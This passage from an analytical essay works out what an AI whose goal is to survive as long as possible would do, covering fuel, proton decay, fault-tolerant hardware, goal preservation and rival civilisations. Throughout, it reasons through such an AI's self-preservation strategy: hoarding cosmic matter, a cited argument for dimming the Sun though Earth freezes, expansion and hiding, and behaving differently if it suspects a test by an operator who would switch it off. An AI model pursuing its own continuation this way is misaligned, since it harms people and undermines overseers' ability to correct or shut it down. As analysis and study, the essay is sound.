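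Only when everything the AI owns is at the same temperature does it need the sky. If its matter has a constant heat capacity $C$ and a temperature in kelvins $x$ times that of the sky, the number of bits it can erase by letting heat flow out to the sky is

$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

For matter at 300 K under a 3 K sky, the part in brackets is about 94. If the AI waits until the sky has cooled to 0.003 K, that value rises to about 100,000, so waiting allows roughly a thousand times as many erasures. An AI that used the heat immediately would get hardly any more erasures later, because its matter would then cool along with the sky.

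Bennett and colleagues pointed out that an AI could put off even this choice by trapping some of the background radiation in a large box and sending its waste heat there. The AI would keep control of the heat and could use the box again after the sky had cooled. It would have to wait only once it ran out of matter to build boxes.

The factor of $10^{30}$ therefore doesn't measure what an AI would lose by thinking today. A colder sky makes leftover heat more useful, but that matters only after the AI has used up all its better sources. The argument for gathering matter early still holds, and Bennett and colleagues thought it was stronger than before, because the cooling sky gives even lukewarm, inert matter some value. They also doubted that the benefit of waiting would remain in a more realistic model, since cold radiation exchanges heat very slowly and no insulation is perfect.

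### What another star would buy

How long a store lasts depends on how much of its energy the AI can release. Converting one solar mass completely would give

$$E = Mc^2 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{47} \text{ joules}$$

At a steady megawatt, roughly what a thousand electric heaters use, this would last about $6 \times 10^{33}$ years, and $10^{22}$ solar masses would last $10^{22}$ times as long. In this case, every extra kilogram gives the AI about 2,800 more years, however much it already has, so more fuel is always worth having.

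Fusing hydrogen, as stars do, releases only about 0.7% of its mass as energy. An AI limited to fusion would last about $4 \times 10^{31}$ years on a solar mass of hydrogen. Krauss and Starkman suggested converting all of the mass to energy by making tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost at once into radiation, but nobody knows how to build a machine that does this.

How an AI converts matter into energy also determines how urgently it would need to put out the stars. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argued on LessWrong that an AI seeking a long life would dim the Sun to save its hydrogen for fuel, even though the Earth would freeze. That makes sense if fusion is the AI's only source of energy. But Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so an AI that can convert matter completely would lose little by letting the Sun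 shine. It might still want the Sun's matter, but it would be in less of a hurry to save it.

The second case is very different because matter itself may decay. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons, which are in every atom, eventually break down into lighter particles, though nobody has observed this. Sandberg and colleagues put the proton's lifetime at no less than $10^{34}$ years for kinds of decay that detectors can readily recognise. Bennett and colleagues give a much weaker bound of about $10^{29}$ years, which allows for decays that would leave almost no trace.

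If protons have a mean life $T$, a stock of matter shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in every period of length $T$. A stock with initial mass $M$ falls to one kilogram after

$$t = T\ln\left(\frac{M}{1\text{ kg}}\right)$$

This is about $70\,T$ for one solar mass and $120\,T$ for $10^{22}$ solar masses. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach roughly that much matter, but about 85% of it is dark matter, which might not be usable. So even if the AI could keep all of it in one store, the stock would last less than twice as long as one solar mass.

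Each time the AI doubles its stock of matter, it can last about $0.7\,T$ longer. Going from half the reachable universe to all of it would therefore add only as much time as going from one kilogram to two. But if $T$ is $10^{34}$ years, that is still $7 \times 10^{33}$ years, and an AI that didn't discount the future would want that extra time.

The two cases combine if the AI uses a constant power $P$ while the rest of its store decays. Assuming it can't capture the energy that the decay releases, the store lasts for

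$$t = T\ln\left(1 + \frac{Mc^2}{PT}\right)$$

For a megawatt and a mean life of $10^{34}$ years, this gives:

| Store, in solar masses | Years if matter is stable | Years if protons decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 \times 10^{33}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{34}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{33}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | $6 \times 10^{45}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{35}$ |
| $10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{55}$ | $5 \times 10^{35}$ |

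If matter decays, a trillion solar masses would let the AI last about sixty times as long as one solar mass would. Ten billion times more matter than that would not quite double its lifespan. Capturing the energy from the decay would add at most another $10^{34}$ years.

The AI might protect its fuel by storing it in black holes. Dyson estimated that a black hole with the mass of the Sun takes about $10^{64}$ years to evaporate, and a larger one takes far longer. But the AI's computers and repair machines would still contain protons. It would have to keep replacing them with new matter made from stored energy, and nobody knows whether it could do that for so long.

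These lifetimes assume that nothing else destroys the AI first. At a one-in-a-million risk of destruction each year, an AI would need only about 350 kilograms of fuel to run at a megawatt for its expected million years. With ten tonnes, its chance of ever running out of fuel would be less than one in a billion. Until it had made itself almost perfectly safe, it would do better to use extra matter for shielding and spare parts than for fuel.

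Discounting has a similar effect. Less than a kilogram of fuel would keep the AI running for 2,000 years, and if it discounted the future at 1% a year, all the years after that would be worth only a few billionths of the total. It might still want more matter for protection, but it would have almost no use for a star's worth of fuel.

### Years or thoughts

An AI can also last longer by using less power. If matter is stable, cutting its power from two megawatts to one gains an AI as much time as doubling its store, without sending an expedition to another star. An AI that wants as many years as possible therefore has a reason to keep its computers small and run them only as much as its safety requires.

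The AI might even spend most of its time switched off, if its goal counts that as existing. It would still need some maintenance. Dyson calculated that even if protons never decay, atoms slowly change places inside solids, so that a rock flows like a liquid over about $10^{65}$ years. A stored program would lose its structure in the same way unless a machine kept repairing it. The AI would also need alarm clocks to wake it, and Krauss and Starkman expected those to fail eventually.

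An AI might instead measure its life by how much it thinks, as Dyson did with "subjective time". Sleeping for a trillion years would then be useful only if it let the AI think more later. But the AI would still have a reason to think slowly, because a civilisation that uses less power can stay colder and so do more thinking with the same matter. Sandberg and colleagues compared two ways for a civilisation to use the ordinary matter in a supercluster. It could use $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ watts for $10^{33}$ years, or 10 billion watts for $5.7 \times 10^{44}$ years. They credit the slower plan with $10^{93}$ erasures and the faster one with $10^{80}$, although the power and temperature they give for the faster plan imply about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Even with that correction, the slower plan allows several hundred times as much thinking.

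There is a limit to how slowly such an AI should think. Bennett and colleagues note that a computer loses less energy to friction when each operation takes longer, but errors keep building up in the meantime. Suppose each operation takes $\tau$ seconds and loses $a/\tau$ joules to friction, while repairs use $b$ joules every second. The energy per operation is

$$\frac{a}{\tau} + b\tau$$

and it is lowest when $\tau = \sqrt{a/b}$. At that speed, the computer uses $2b$ watts, half of it on repairs. An AI that counted years could run the same computer more slowly, but its power would never fall below $b$, so it could at most double its lifespan. To do much better, it would need a smaller computer with fewer parts to repair.

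An AI that wants to have as many thoughts as possible doesn't have that reason to stay small. A computer twice the size uses fuel twice as fast but also thinks twice as fast. If something might destroy the AI, or its fuel is decaying, it has a reason to build a larger computer and do its thinking sooner. Suppose it owned $10^{22}$ solar masses of matter and protons had a mean life of $10^{34}$ years. To use most of the matter's energy before the protons decayed, the AI would have to run at around $6 \times 10^{27}$ watts, about fifteen times the power of the Sun. An AI that wanted to last as many years as possible could run on a megawatt with the same matter.

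The goal in the 2023 comment, to "exist as long as possible", seems to mean surviving for the most years. An AI with that goal would have good reason to gather matter early and store it carefully, but most of the matter would be more useful to it as fuel, shielding or spare parts than as working computers.

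## Whether a growing computer can be kept reliable

Most hardware faults involve no planning, so a glitch is different from a revolt, although the commenter under *Prediction* treated the two as a single event. Enough faults could still destroy an AI's memory or damage its goal, and a larger computer will have more of them.

Suppose a computer has a billion parts, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a given period. The chance that at least one fails is

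$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

With ten billion parts, the chance that at least one fails rises to 99.995%. The commenter was therefore right that some part of a large enough computer will almost certainly fail.

That is a serious problem only if the computer needs every part to work. Suppose the AI replaces each part with three that do the same job and uses the majority answer. A group of three gives a wrong answer only if at least two of its parts fail, which has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. With a billion groups, the chance that any of them fails is about three in a billion. Tripling the number of parts makes the computer about 200 million times less likely to fail.

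Three copies of each part would not be enough for a computer with $10^{21}$ groups, because about 3,000 groups would fail. With five copies, the chance that even one group fails is one in 100,000, and with seven it is about one in 30 trillion. On these figures, a computer a trillion times larger needs only two or three times as many copies of each part. Adding copies is much the same as the double-checking and spare capacity that von Wendt proposed.

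### When the vote counters also fail

This calculation assumes that the vote counters never make errors. If each of a billion counters had a one-in-a-billion chance of making an error, the chance of at least one error would again be 63%.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build a reliable machine even when every part of it can fail. These were lectures, which he published in 1956. His basic part was a "majority organ", which has three inputs and passes on the signal that most of them carry. It gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$. If each input is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

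$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

Suppose a voter makes a mistake 1% of the time and each of its three inputs is wrong 10% of the time. Its output will be wrong about 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs go into another voter, the error rate falls to about 1.4%, and after a few more rounds it settles just above 1%, so errors persist but stop building up. This works only if each voter makes a mistake less than a sixth of the time. With worse voters, every round brings the output closer to being wrong half the time.

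Von Neumann's first complete design tripled the number of parts with each step in the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would have needed about $2 \times 10^{76}$ parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. If no better design existed, the commenter would be right to worry about size.

His better design, called multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, the machine shuffles the lines and sends them through a layer of parts that pushes a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity.

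Von Neumann calculated how large the bundles would have to be if each basic part failed once in 200 operations. With 1,000 lines in a bundle, the chance of a malfunction in one operation was 2.7%. With 10,000 it was $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, and with 20,000 it was $2.8 \times 10^{-19}$. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built to run for eight hours between errors, would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle. He considered bundles of that size impractical with the technology of the time, but 25% more lines would have made the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

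Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a civilisation that slowly used up a supercluster could perform $10^{93}$ erasures. By the same formula, an AI would need about 120,000 lines in each bundle to perform that many operations with only a one-in-a-billion chance of any malfunction. That is less than nine times as many as the machine with 2,500 tubes needs.

The general rule is that the redundancy grows with the logarithm of the machine's size. As Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, explain, a circuit of $N$ perfect parts can be imitated by unreliable ones if the number of parts is multiplied by a factor proportional to

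$$\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. Von Neumann argued for this rule, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) adds that the overhead is small enough that error correction might even save resources, since a designer could achieve the same reliability with less dependable parts.

Gács (1986) pointed out that information stored anywhere in such a computer decays unless the computer actively maintains it. Even a sleeping AI would therefore have to keep comparing copies of its data and replacing the damaged ones.

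### Faults that copies share

All these results assume that faults are independent. Von Neumann's formula for the majority organ holds only if an error in one input doesn't make an error in another more likely. Without that assumption, he could guarantee only that the output's error rate was no more than $\varepsilon + 3\eta$, and this limit gets worse at every step. He also warned that a machine that feeds its outputs back into its inputs might perpetuate its errors, which is why his design shuffles the lines. He called it "unrealistic" to assume that a part always has the same chance of failing, because that chance may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings.

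Even a small proportion of shared faults makes a large difference. Suppose that each part still fails with probability one in a billion, but that one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects every copy in the group. The chance that a group of three fails is then about

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-9} + 3 \times 10^{-18} \approx 10^{-12}$$

With a billion groups, the chance that at least one fails is about one in a thousand, not three in a billion. Going from three copies to four, or even to a million, would hardly help.

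If every copy of a program has the same design error, they will all give the same wrong answer. An AI could write several versions of the program by different methods and compare their results. That would catch many bugs, but the AI would have to check that each version had the same goal, and the versions might all rest on the same mistaken theory of physics.

### Silent errors in today's data centres

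Engineers already have to deal with silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result and nothing reports an error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found the problem in about one in 1,000 of its machines.

Published rates of silent corruption in training large AI models are fairly consistent. Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect their training every one to two weeks (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, hardware failed about every 2.8 hours. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.4% of those failures were silent corruption in a GPU, or about one every eight days.

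*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At that rate, a single GPU would run for over 200 years between incidents, while a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

At the same rate, a machine with a trillion GPUs would have about half a million incidents an hour. But the monitoring slowed training by only 0.86%. The system used checks that took little computation to look for suspicious results, then repeated those calculations when a GPU would otherwise have been idle, rather than running everything three times. The slowdown need not grow much with the machine's size, since the method adds little communication between GPUs. The number of missed errors would still grow unless the checks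 became stricter, and Lei and colleagues know of at least one faulty GPU that their system missed.

Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a defective GPU that produced errors again later, not from a random fault on a healthy chip. One GPU passed all its tests after a restart, then failed again a month later. This partly helps an AI that wants a reliable computer, because it can find the defective chips and remove them. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second.

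New defects keep appearing, though. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that about 40% first showed errors around a year after they went into service, apparently because of ageing. The errors usually became more frequent after that. Standard tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs, since many failed only on particular calculations with particular data. If an AI installed a billion identical chips on the same day and gave them all the same work, many might start to fail at about the same time and on the same calculations, and majority votes protect least well against faults like these.

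Chips can also fail together because of their surroundings. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists high temperatures and heavy workloads as causes of silent corruption, and warns that radiation may become a larger problem if companies put data centres in space. Within a chip, one fault often damages several bits at once, and in the simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most errors flipped more than one bit. An AI would do better to keep its copies on machines of different ages and designs, in different places.

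A hardware fault can also do damage that outlasts the fault. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations while training small language models. Some errors caused a sharp drop in performance that later training mostly repaired. Errors in the calculations that determine how much weight a model gives to each word caused little disruption at first but left the most lasting damage. To address this, they ran those calculations twice and monitored the rest with checks that took less computation, which slowed training by between 1.65% and 6.76%.

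A brief fault could therefore permanently change the mind of an AI that learned throughout its life. Xia and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models' aims had changed. Random damage seems far more likely to make a mind worse at its work than to give it a coherent new goal and the ability to pursue it. If so, very few glitches would lead to a revolt.

### Preserving a goal for a trillion years

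A goal could still change in a machine that never made an error. The most detailed study I know of on how to prevent this is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), published by the research organisation Forethought. It examines whether an institution run by AI systems could pursue its founders' goals for millions or even trillions of years.

They thought that preserving the goal itself would be fairly easy. An institution could store a whole digital mind and restart it whenever a new question came up, whereas we can't ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a new technology. Error correction would protect each copy and make it very hard for anything like a disease to evolve among the AIs, because evolution depends on copying errors. The institution could also keep copies in many places and replace any that an accident destroyed.

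The harder problem is that an AI has to learn in order to act competently, and what it learns may change what it wants. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the hardware is working exactly as it should. Finnveden and colleagues suggested several safeguards:

- For important decisions, the institution could restart the original AI, which has had no chance to change. It could give several copies the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed.
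- It could often reset working AIs to a version it had already tested.
- AIs that knew less about a task could supervise those that knew more, and stop any action that looked catastrophic.
- If a particular argument kept changing the AIs' goals, the institution could stop them from ever encountering it. In the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

The last of these is very close to what the commenter expected an AI with a survival goal to do. An AI that stops doing research and only follows routines has fewer occasions to change its mind, so protecting its goal would give it another reason to stop research once it knew enough. It would then be less prepared for surprises. Finnveden and colleagues noted that an institution that halted progress too early might never leave the Earth and would die with it.

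An AI that regarded its memories as part of itself might find the resets unacceptable, seeing each one as a partial death, but an AI that wanted its original program to keep running would lose nothing by them. Otherwise, a survival goal should be easier to preserve than most of the goals in the study, such as protecting democracy, because it needs less interpretation once the AI has settled what counts as surviving.

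Finnveden and colleagues thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They were more confident that the probability was at least 20%. They considered the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they could not rule out every way a goal might drift. Their conclusion also depends on people first learning how to give AIs the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues expected to be possible with enough time and effort.

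Some threats would remain even if the goal never changed. The researchers were unsure how much control an institution would need, mainly because of cybersecurity, since one hack might do more harm in a highly centralised world. They also mentioned vacuum decay set off by physics research, powerful aliens and the eventual loss of usable energy.

### How large one machine can be

Futurists call a computer the size of a giant planet a "Jupiter brain". *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews the physical limits on such machines, including limits on density, speed, size, heat and communication. The limits on size, heat and communication give an AI strong reasons to build many computers instead of one.

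*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a signal takes at most $2R/c$ to cross a sphere of radius $R$, where $c$ is the speed of light. For a computer the size of Jupiter, that is just under half a second. Whether this is slow depends on how fast the individual processors work. Here is how many steps a processor running at a billion steps per second would complete while a signal crossed machines of different sizes:

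| Size of the machine | Time to cross it at light speed | Steps completed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.47 seconds | 470 million |
| Planetary system as wide as Neptune's orbit | 8.3 hours | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Milky Way | about 100,000 years | $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

Signals in the human brain take up to about a tenth of a second to arrive, and a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about ten times while a signal travels. To keep the same ratio, a computer the size of Jupiter would have to slow its processors to about 20 steps a second, and one as large as the galaxy could take only one step every 10,000 years.

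An AI that wanted to survive as long as possible might not mind thinking that slowly. If its matter lasted $10^{34}$ years, it could still send a signal across the galaxy $10^{29}$ times. But it would need faster parts near any danger, and those parts would have to act without waiting for the rest.

Heat sets a tighter limit. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, but its surface grows only with the square, so a larger computer has less surface through which to cool each part. If every cubic metre produces $q$ watts, the surface must reach a temperature $T$ at which

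$$\frac{qR}{3} = \sigma T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, about $5.7 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A computer the size of Jupiter that used just one watt per cubic metre, roughly a thousandth of what a human body uses, would have a surface at about 4,500 K. That would melt any metal, and the inside would be hotter still. To keep its surface at room temperature, it could use only about 20 millionths of a watt per cubic metre.

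If the AI divided the same matter into balls two metres across and spread them far enough apart that they didn't heat one another, each cubic metre could use about 1,400 watts at room temperature, 70 million times as much. More efficient computing would reduce the heat, but error correction would always produce some because of the Landauer limit.

Gravity also limits how much matter an AI can add to one solid computer. Above a few times the mass of Jupiter, a cold body gets smaller as it gains mass, because its own weight crushes its atoms together. No known kind of cold matter can support more than about three times the mass of the Sun, so a heavier computer would collapse into a black hole.

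Machines in orbit around one another don't have to support each other's weight, but even they can't be packed too closely. A mass $M$ becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of

$$r = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. This is about three kilometres for the Sun. For $2 \times 10^{20}$ Suns, the equivalent of all the energy that Krauss and Starkman thought an AI could beam home, it is about 62 million light-years. An AI that gathered that much matter would have to spread it over a region more than 120 million light-years across, or let some of it become black holes.

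### Keeping distant machines in agreement

Dividing a computer into separate machines makes its faults more independent, because a meteor or a cooling failure at one machine won't affect the others. But errors also take longer to find and correct. When Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how many backup copies an AI would need, they assumed that the surviving copies quickly replaced any that failed, which may be impossible over long distances.

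Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its memory, and each becomes corrupted about once every $L$ years. If it takes an average of $\tau$ years to notice and repair a corrupted copy, the average time before two are corrupted at once is

$$\frac{5L}{6} + \frac{L^2}{6\tau}$$

After that, the AI can no longer rely on a majority vote. Let $L$ be a million years and $\tau$ the time a signal takes to travel from one copy to another and back. If the copies are on opposite sides of a planetary system, the majority lasts almost 90 trillion years. If they orbit neighbouring stars five light-years apart, it lasts about 17 billion years. If they are 100,000 light-years apart, it lasts only about 1.7 million years, which is hardly better than a single copy.

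The AI could therefore keep a group of copies around each star and have each group correct its own errors. The groups would still serve as backups for one another if a whole planetary system were destroyed. Most repairs would be local, so the distance between stars would matter much less.

That arrangement protects information well but makes it harder for the groups to keep agreeing on what to do. Each would face different problems and learn different things, and a vote can't show whether two groups disagree because one is corrupted or because they have seen different evidence. They could still compare anything that should never change, such as their goal and the original program. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that all the groups could carry the same rules for settling any other differences.

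They also saw an advantage in having one central authority interpret the goal for everyone, as far as the speed of light allowed. But a group across the galaxy would wait 200,000 years for an answer. If its goal had changed by then, it might ignore the answer, and the AI would have to deal with a disloyal copy that had had 200,000 years to prepare.

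## Whether possible rivals keep research and expansion worthwhile

A rival from another part of the universe could have had far longer to prepare than a disloyal copy. Von Wendt replied to the commenter under *Prediction* that an AI could still gain expected utility by becoming more intelligent until it could rule out such a rival with complete certainty. For an AI that wants to survive, greater expected utility means a longer expected life.

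### Why a rival differs from an asteroid

Unlike an asteroid, a rival can adapt to an AI's defences. Suppose an AI buries itself deeply enough to survive any impact by an object less than 100 kilometres wide, and larger objects hit its planet once in a hundred billion years. The AI can calculate the risk, accept it and stop studying asteroids. But a rival could measure the depth of the shelter and send a larger object, or ignore the shelter and break into the AI's software.

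The AI stops researching asteroids once its protection is so good that new knowledge would not change what it does. But it can't tell how good its protection against a rival is, because that depends on what the rival has discovered. Nobody knows of a fixed defence that would stop every possible attacker.

Physics may still limit what an attacker can do. Any weapon needs energy, and as far as anyone knows, none can travel faster than light. If two AIs had discovered everything useful about weapons and defences, the one with more matter in better positions would have the advantage. Each would then have a reason to gather matter because of its rival, but little reason to turn that matter into computers.

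### How much research a small chance justifies

The AI can never be completely certain that it has no rivals, so von Wendt's condition always holds. But a gain in expected utility may be smaller than the risk the AI takes to get it.

Suppose the AI has a probability $p$ of ever meeting a hostile rival. With its present computer it would lose half the time, and each doubling of the computer cuts its chance of losing by a tenth. Each doubling also carries a one-in-a-billion risk of destroying the AI, perhaps through a revolt. The $k$th doubling is worthwhile if

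$$0.05\,p \times 0.9^{\,k-1} > 10^{-9}$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the AI should double its computer 103 times, which would take a one-kilogram computer to about five times the mass of the Sun. If $p$ is one in a million, it should stop after 38 doublings, and if $p$ is one in a billion, it shouldn't start. A small chance of a rival can therefore justify an enormous computer, but not an unlimited one. Any chance of a rival, however small, would justify doubling forever only if growth were perfectly safe, and even then the AI might have a better use for the matter.

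More intelligence also makes no difference against a rival the AI would beat anyway, or one so far ahead that the AI would lose anyway. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so a rival could easily have a head start of 100 million years, and another thousand years of research might do little to close that gap.

If dark energy keeps a constant density, the danger from distant rivals should eventually end. After clusters of galaxies have separated, in about 120 billion years, no rival leaving another cluster could reach the AI unless faster-than-light travel is possible. The AI would still have to watch for rivals already on their way or inside its cluster. But its fuel could last many times longer than 120 billion years, so for almost all of its life no new rival could set out from another cluster and reach it.

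### Expanding, hiding and bargaining

Until then, the AI could take as much territory as possible, try to stay hidden, or make a deal. Let $q$ be the chance that a hostile rival ever reaches it, and $\ell$ the chance that it dies if one does. The safest policy is the one with the lowest $q\ell$.

Suppose a hidden AI has a 20% chance of a hostile encounter and a 90% chance of dying in one, for an 18% total risk of being killed. Expansion gives it more copies, more fuel and earlier warning, which cuts the chance of dying in an encounter to 40%. But expansion also makes the AI easier to notice, so it is safer only if the chance of a hostile encounter stays below 45%.

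Hiding works best if stronger rivals are already widespread and attack only what they notice. It works badly against a rival that takes every star it reaches, because that rival will arrive whether or not it knows the AI is there. Hiding also can't call back the radio signals from the AI's makers, which are already travelling outward at the speed of light. A hiding AI would have a reason to keep its computers small, because large ones give off more heat.

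An AI that shares computing power with a rival could get a promise not to attack in return, though Von Wendt thought it would gain nothing. That promise is valuable if the rival could do serious damage, so bargaining works best for an AI that is already strong.

An AI that wants to survive may be unusually willing to share fuel with rivals. Suppose it runs a one-megawatt machine on $10^{22}$ solar masses of fuel, and protons have a mean life of $10^{34}$ years. Giving half the fuel to a rival would shorten the AI's life by only about 1.4%. If losing a war meant immediate death, the AI should share unless it had more than a 98.6% chance of winning. If matter never decayed, giving up half the fuel would halve the AI's life, so war would be more tempting.

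The two sides would also need to verify each other's goals, and if they were a million light-years apart, any inspection report would be a million years old by the time it arrived.

Possible rivals also create strategic complications that Bostrom said nobody yet fully understood. For example, fear of a rival can bring back arms races, in which an AI might develop a dangerous technology that a singleton would leave alone.

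Another of Bostrom's complications is that a superintelligence might suspect it is in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its best way to survive would then depend on why the simulation existed. If the operator was testing whether the AI would seize the galaxy, and planned to switch it off if it did, expansion would be fatal.

### What astronomers have looked for

An AI choosing between these policies would want to know whether anyone else had already expanded. Astronomers have searched for one likely sign, the waste heat from machines that run on starlight. Such machines have to give off the energy they collect, mostly as infrared light if they are at a few hundred kelvins. A swarm of them collecting a star's light is called a Dyson sphere, and a civilisation might build Dyson spheres throughout a galaxy.

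The Ĝ survey, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology, looks for such galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports its first large search, which used WISE space telescope images to look for galaxies with extreme infrared emission. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets tighter limits by treating all of a galaxy's light at two infrared wavelengths as possible waste heat.

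In the survey's latest paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) instead modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole and looked for heat beyond what these would produce.

| Search | Galaxies | Share of starlight it could limit or detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | 50% to 85% | None turned more than 85% into heat; 50 were bright enough for more than 50% |
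| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | typically 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours | At most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more into heat at 300 K |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 4% to 5% in old, quiet galaxies; about 20% in dusty ones | No detections; fewer than 2.6% of similar galaxies turn 25% into heat |

The limits on the share of galaxies that give off detectable waste heat come from the chance of finding none. If that share were $f$, the chance of finding none among $N$ galaxies would be $(1-f)^N$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/N$. For 19,617 galaxies, $3/N$ is about one in 6,500.

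Dust and black holes can hide or imitate waste heat. Huang and colleagues left out galaxies whose colours suggested a very active black hole or rapid star formation. This could have excluded a real civilisation, but including those galaxies barely changed their limits. Curtis and colleagues modelled M77, a galaxy with a bright central black hole, and their model assigned 18% of the starlight to Dyson spheres. When they excluded the galaxy's centre, the estimate fell to 10% and was uncertain enough to be consistent with zero.

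Curtis and colleagues also describe a 2016 search by B. C. Lacki for much colder galaxies, completely enclosed, that would radiate just above the temperature of empty space. Lacki found none among roughly three million galaxies. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes from radio searches that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies contains a transmitter with the apparent power of an entire galaxy.

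Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined about five million stars in our own galaxy, all within 1,000 light-years of Earth. They reported seven candidates for Dyson spheres, all small red stars that gave off 7% to 17% of their energy as unexplained infrared light.

Later observations showed that the radio source near one candidate was a distant galaxy with an active black hole, which also produced most of the longer-wavelength infrared light. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked old images of the other six candidates and three newer ones. They found strong evidence of background objects for two of the nine, weaker evidence for five and no obvious sign for two.

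Candidate D was one of the two that looked clean. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared light came from a galaxy almost directly behind the star. The archival checks therefore can't rule out the same explanation for the other clean candidate. Even if the chance of such an alignment were one in a million per star, about five should occur among five million stars.

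### Why fast expanders might be out of sight

The simplest explanation for these results is that expanding civilisations are rare. Griffith and colleagues cite Hart's argument that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this would take 1 to 100 million years, even at a thousandth to a hundredth of the speed of light. Most galaxies should therefore be either empty or full, and the surveys suggest that few nearby galaxies are full of machines that use much of the starlight.

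But the surveys cover only a small part of what an AI could reach. The 19,617 galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are about a millionth of the 20 billion that Ord estimated are reachable. A typical galaxy in the sample is roughly 280 million light-years away, so we see it as it was 280 million years ago.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding civilisations could already hold much of the universe without our seeing them. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the region it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No civilisation like ours can arise inside its territory.

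Hanson and colleagues start from how early humanity appeared. If advanced life has to get through $n$ very unlikely steps, the chance that it appears within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. They took six as a middle estimate for $n$, so a planet that stayed habitable ten times longer would have a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Many small stars will last hundreds of times longer than the Sun, or more, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we exist now, because they would soon fill the universe and leave no room for civilisations that would have appeared later.

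We might not see rivals because they expand so fast. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away, and space itself isn't expanding. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, we could see it coming for a billion years before it arrived. At 99%, we would have only about ten million years of warning.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If that is right, an AI from Earth could not turn the whole reachable universe into a computer, since 30 million galaxies are about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord estimates are reachable. It would have a strong reason to expand at once, and hiding would probably fail as other civilisations expanded toward it.

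These estimates depend heavily on our own case. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical of when grabby civilisations begin, and they estimate $n$ partly from how long life took to appear on Earth and how long the planet will stay habitable. One figure suggests about four unlikely steps and the other about twelve. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life, we may not be early at all. Hanson and colleagues doubt this because life might take many different paths, including on ocean-covered worlds.

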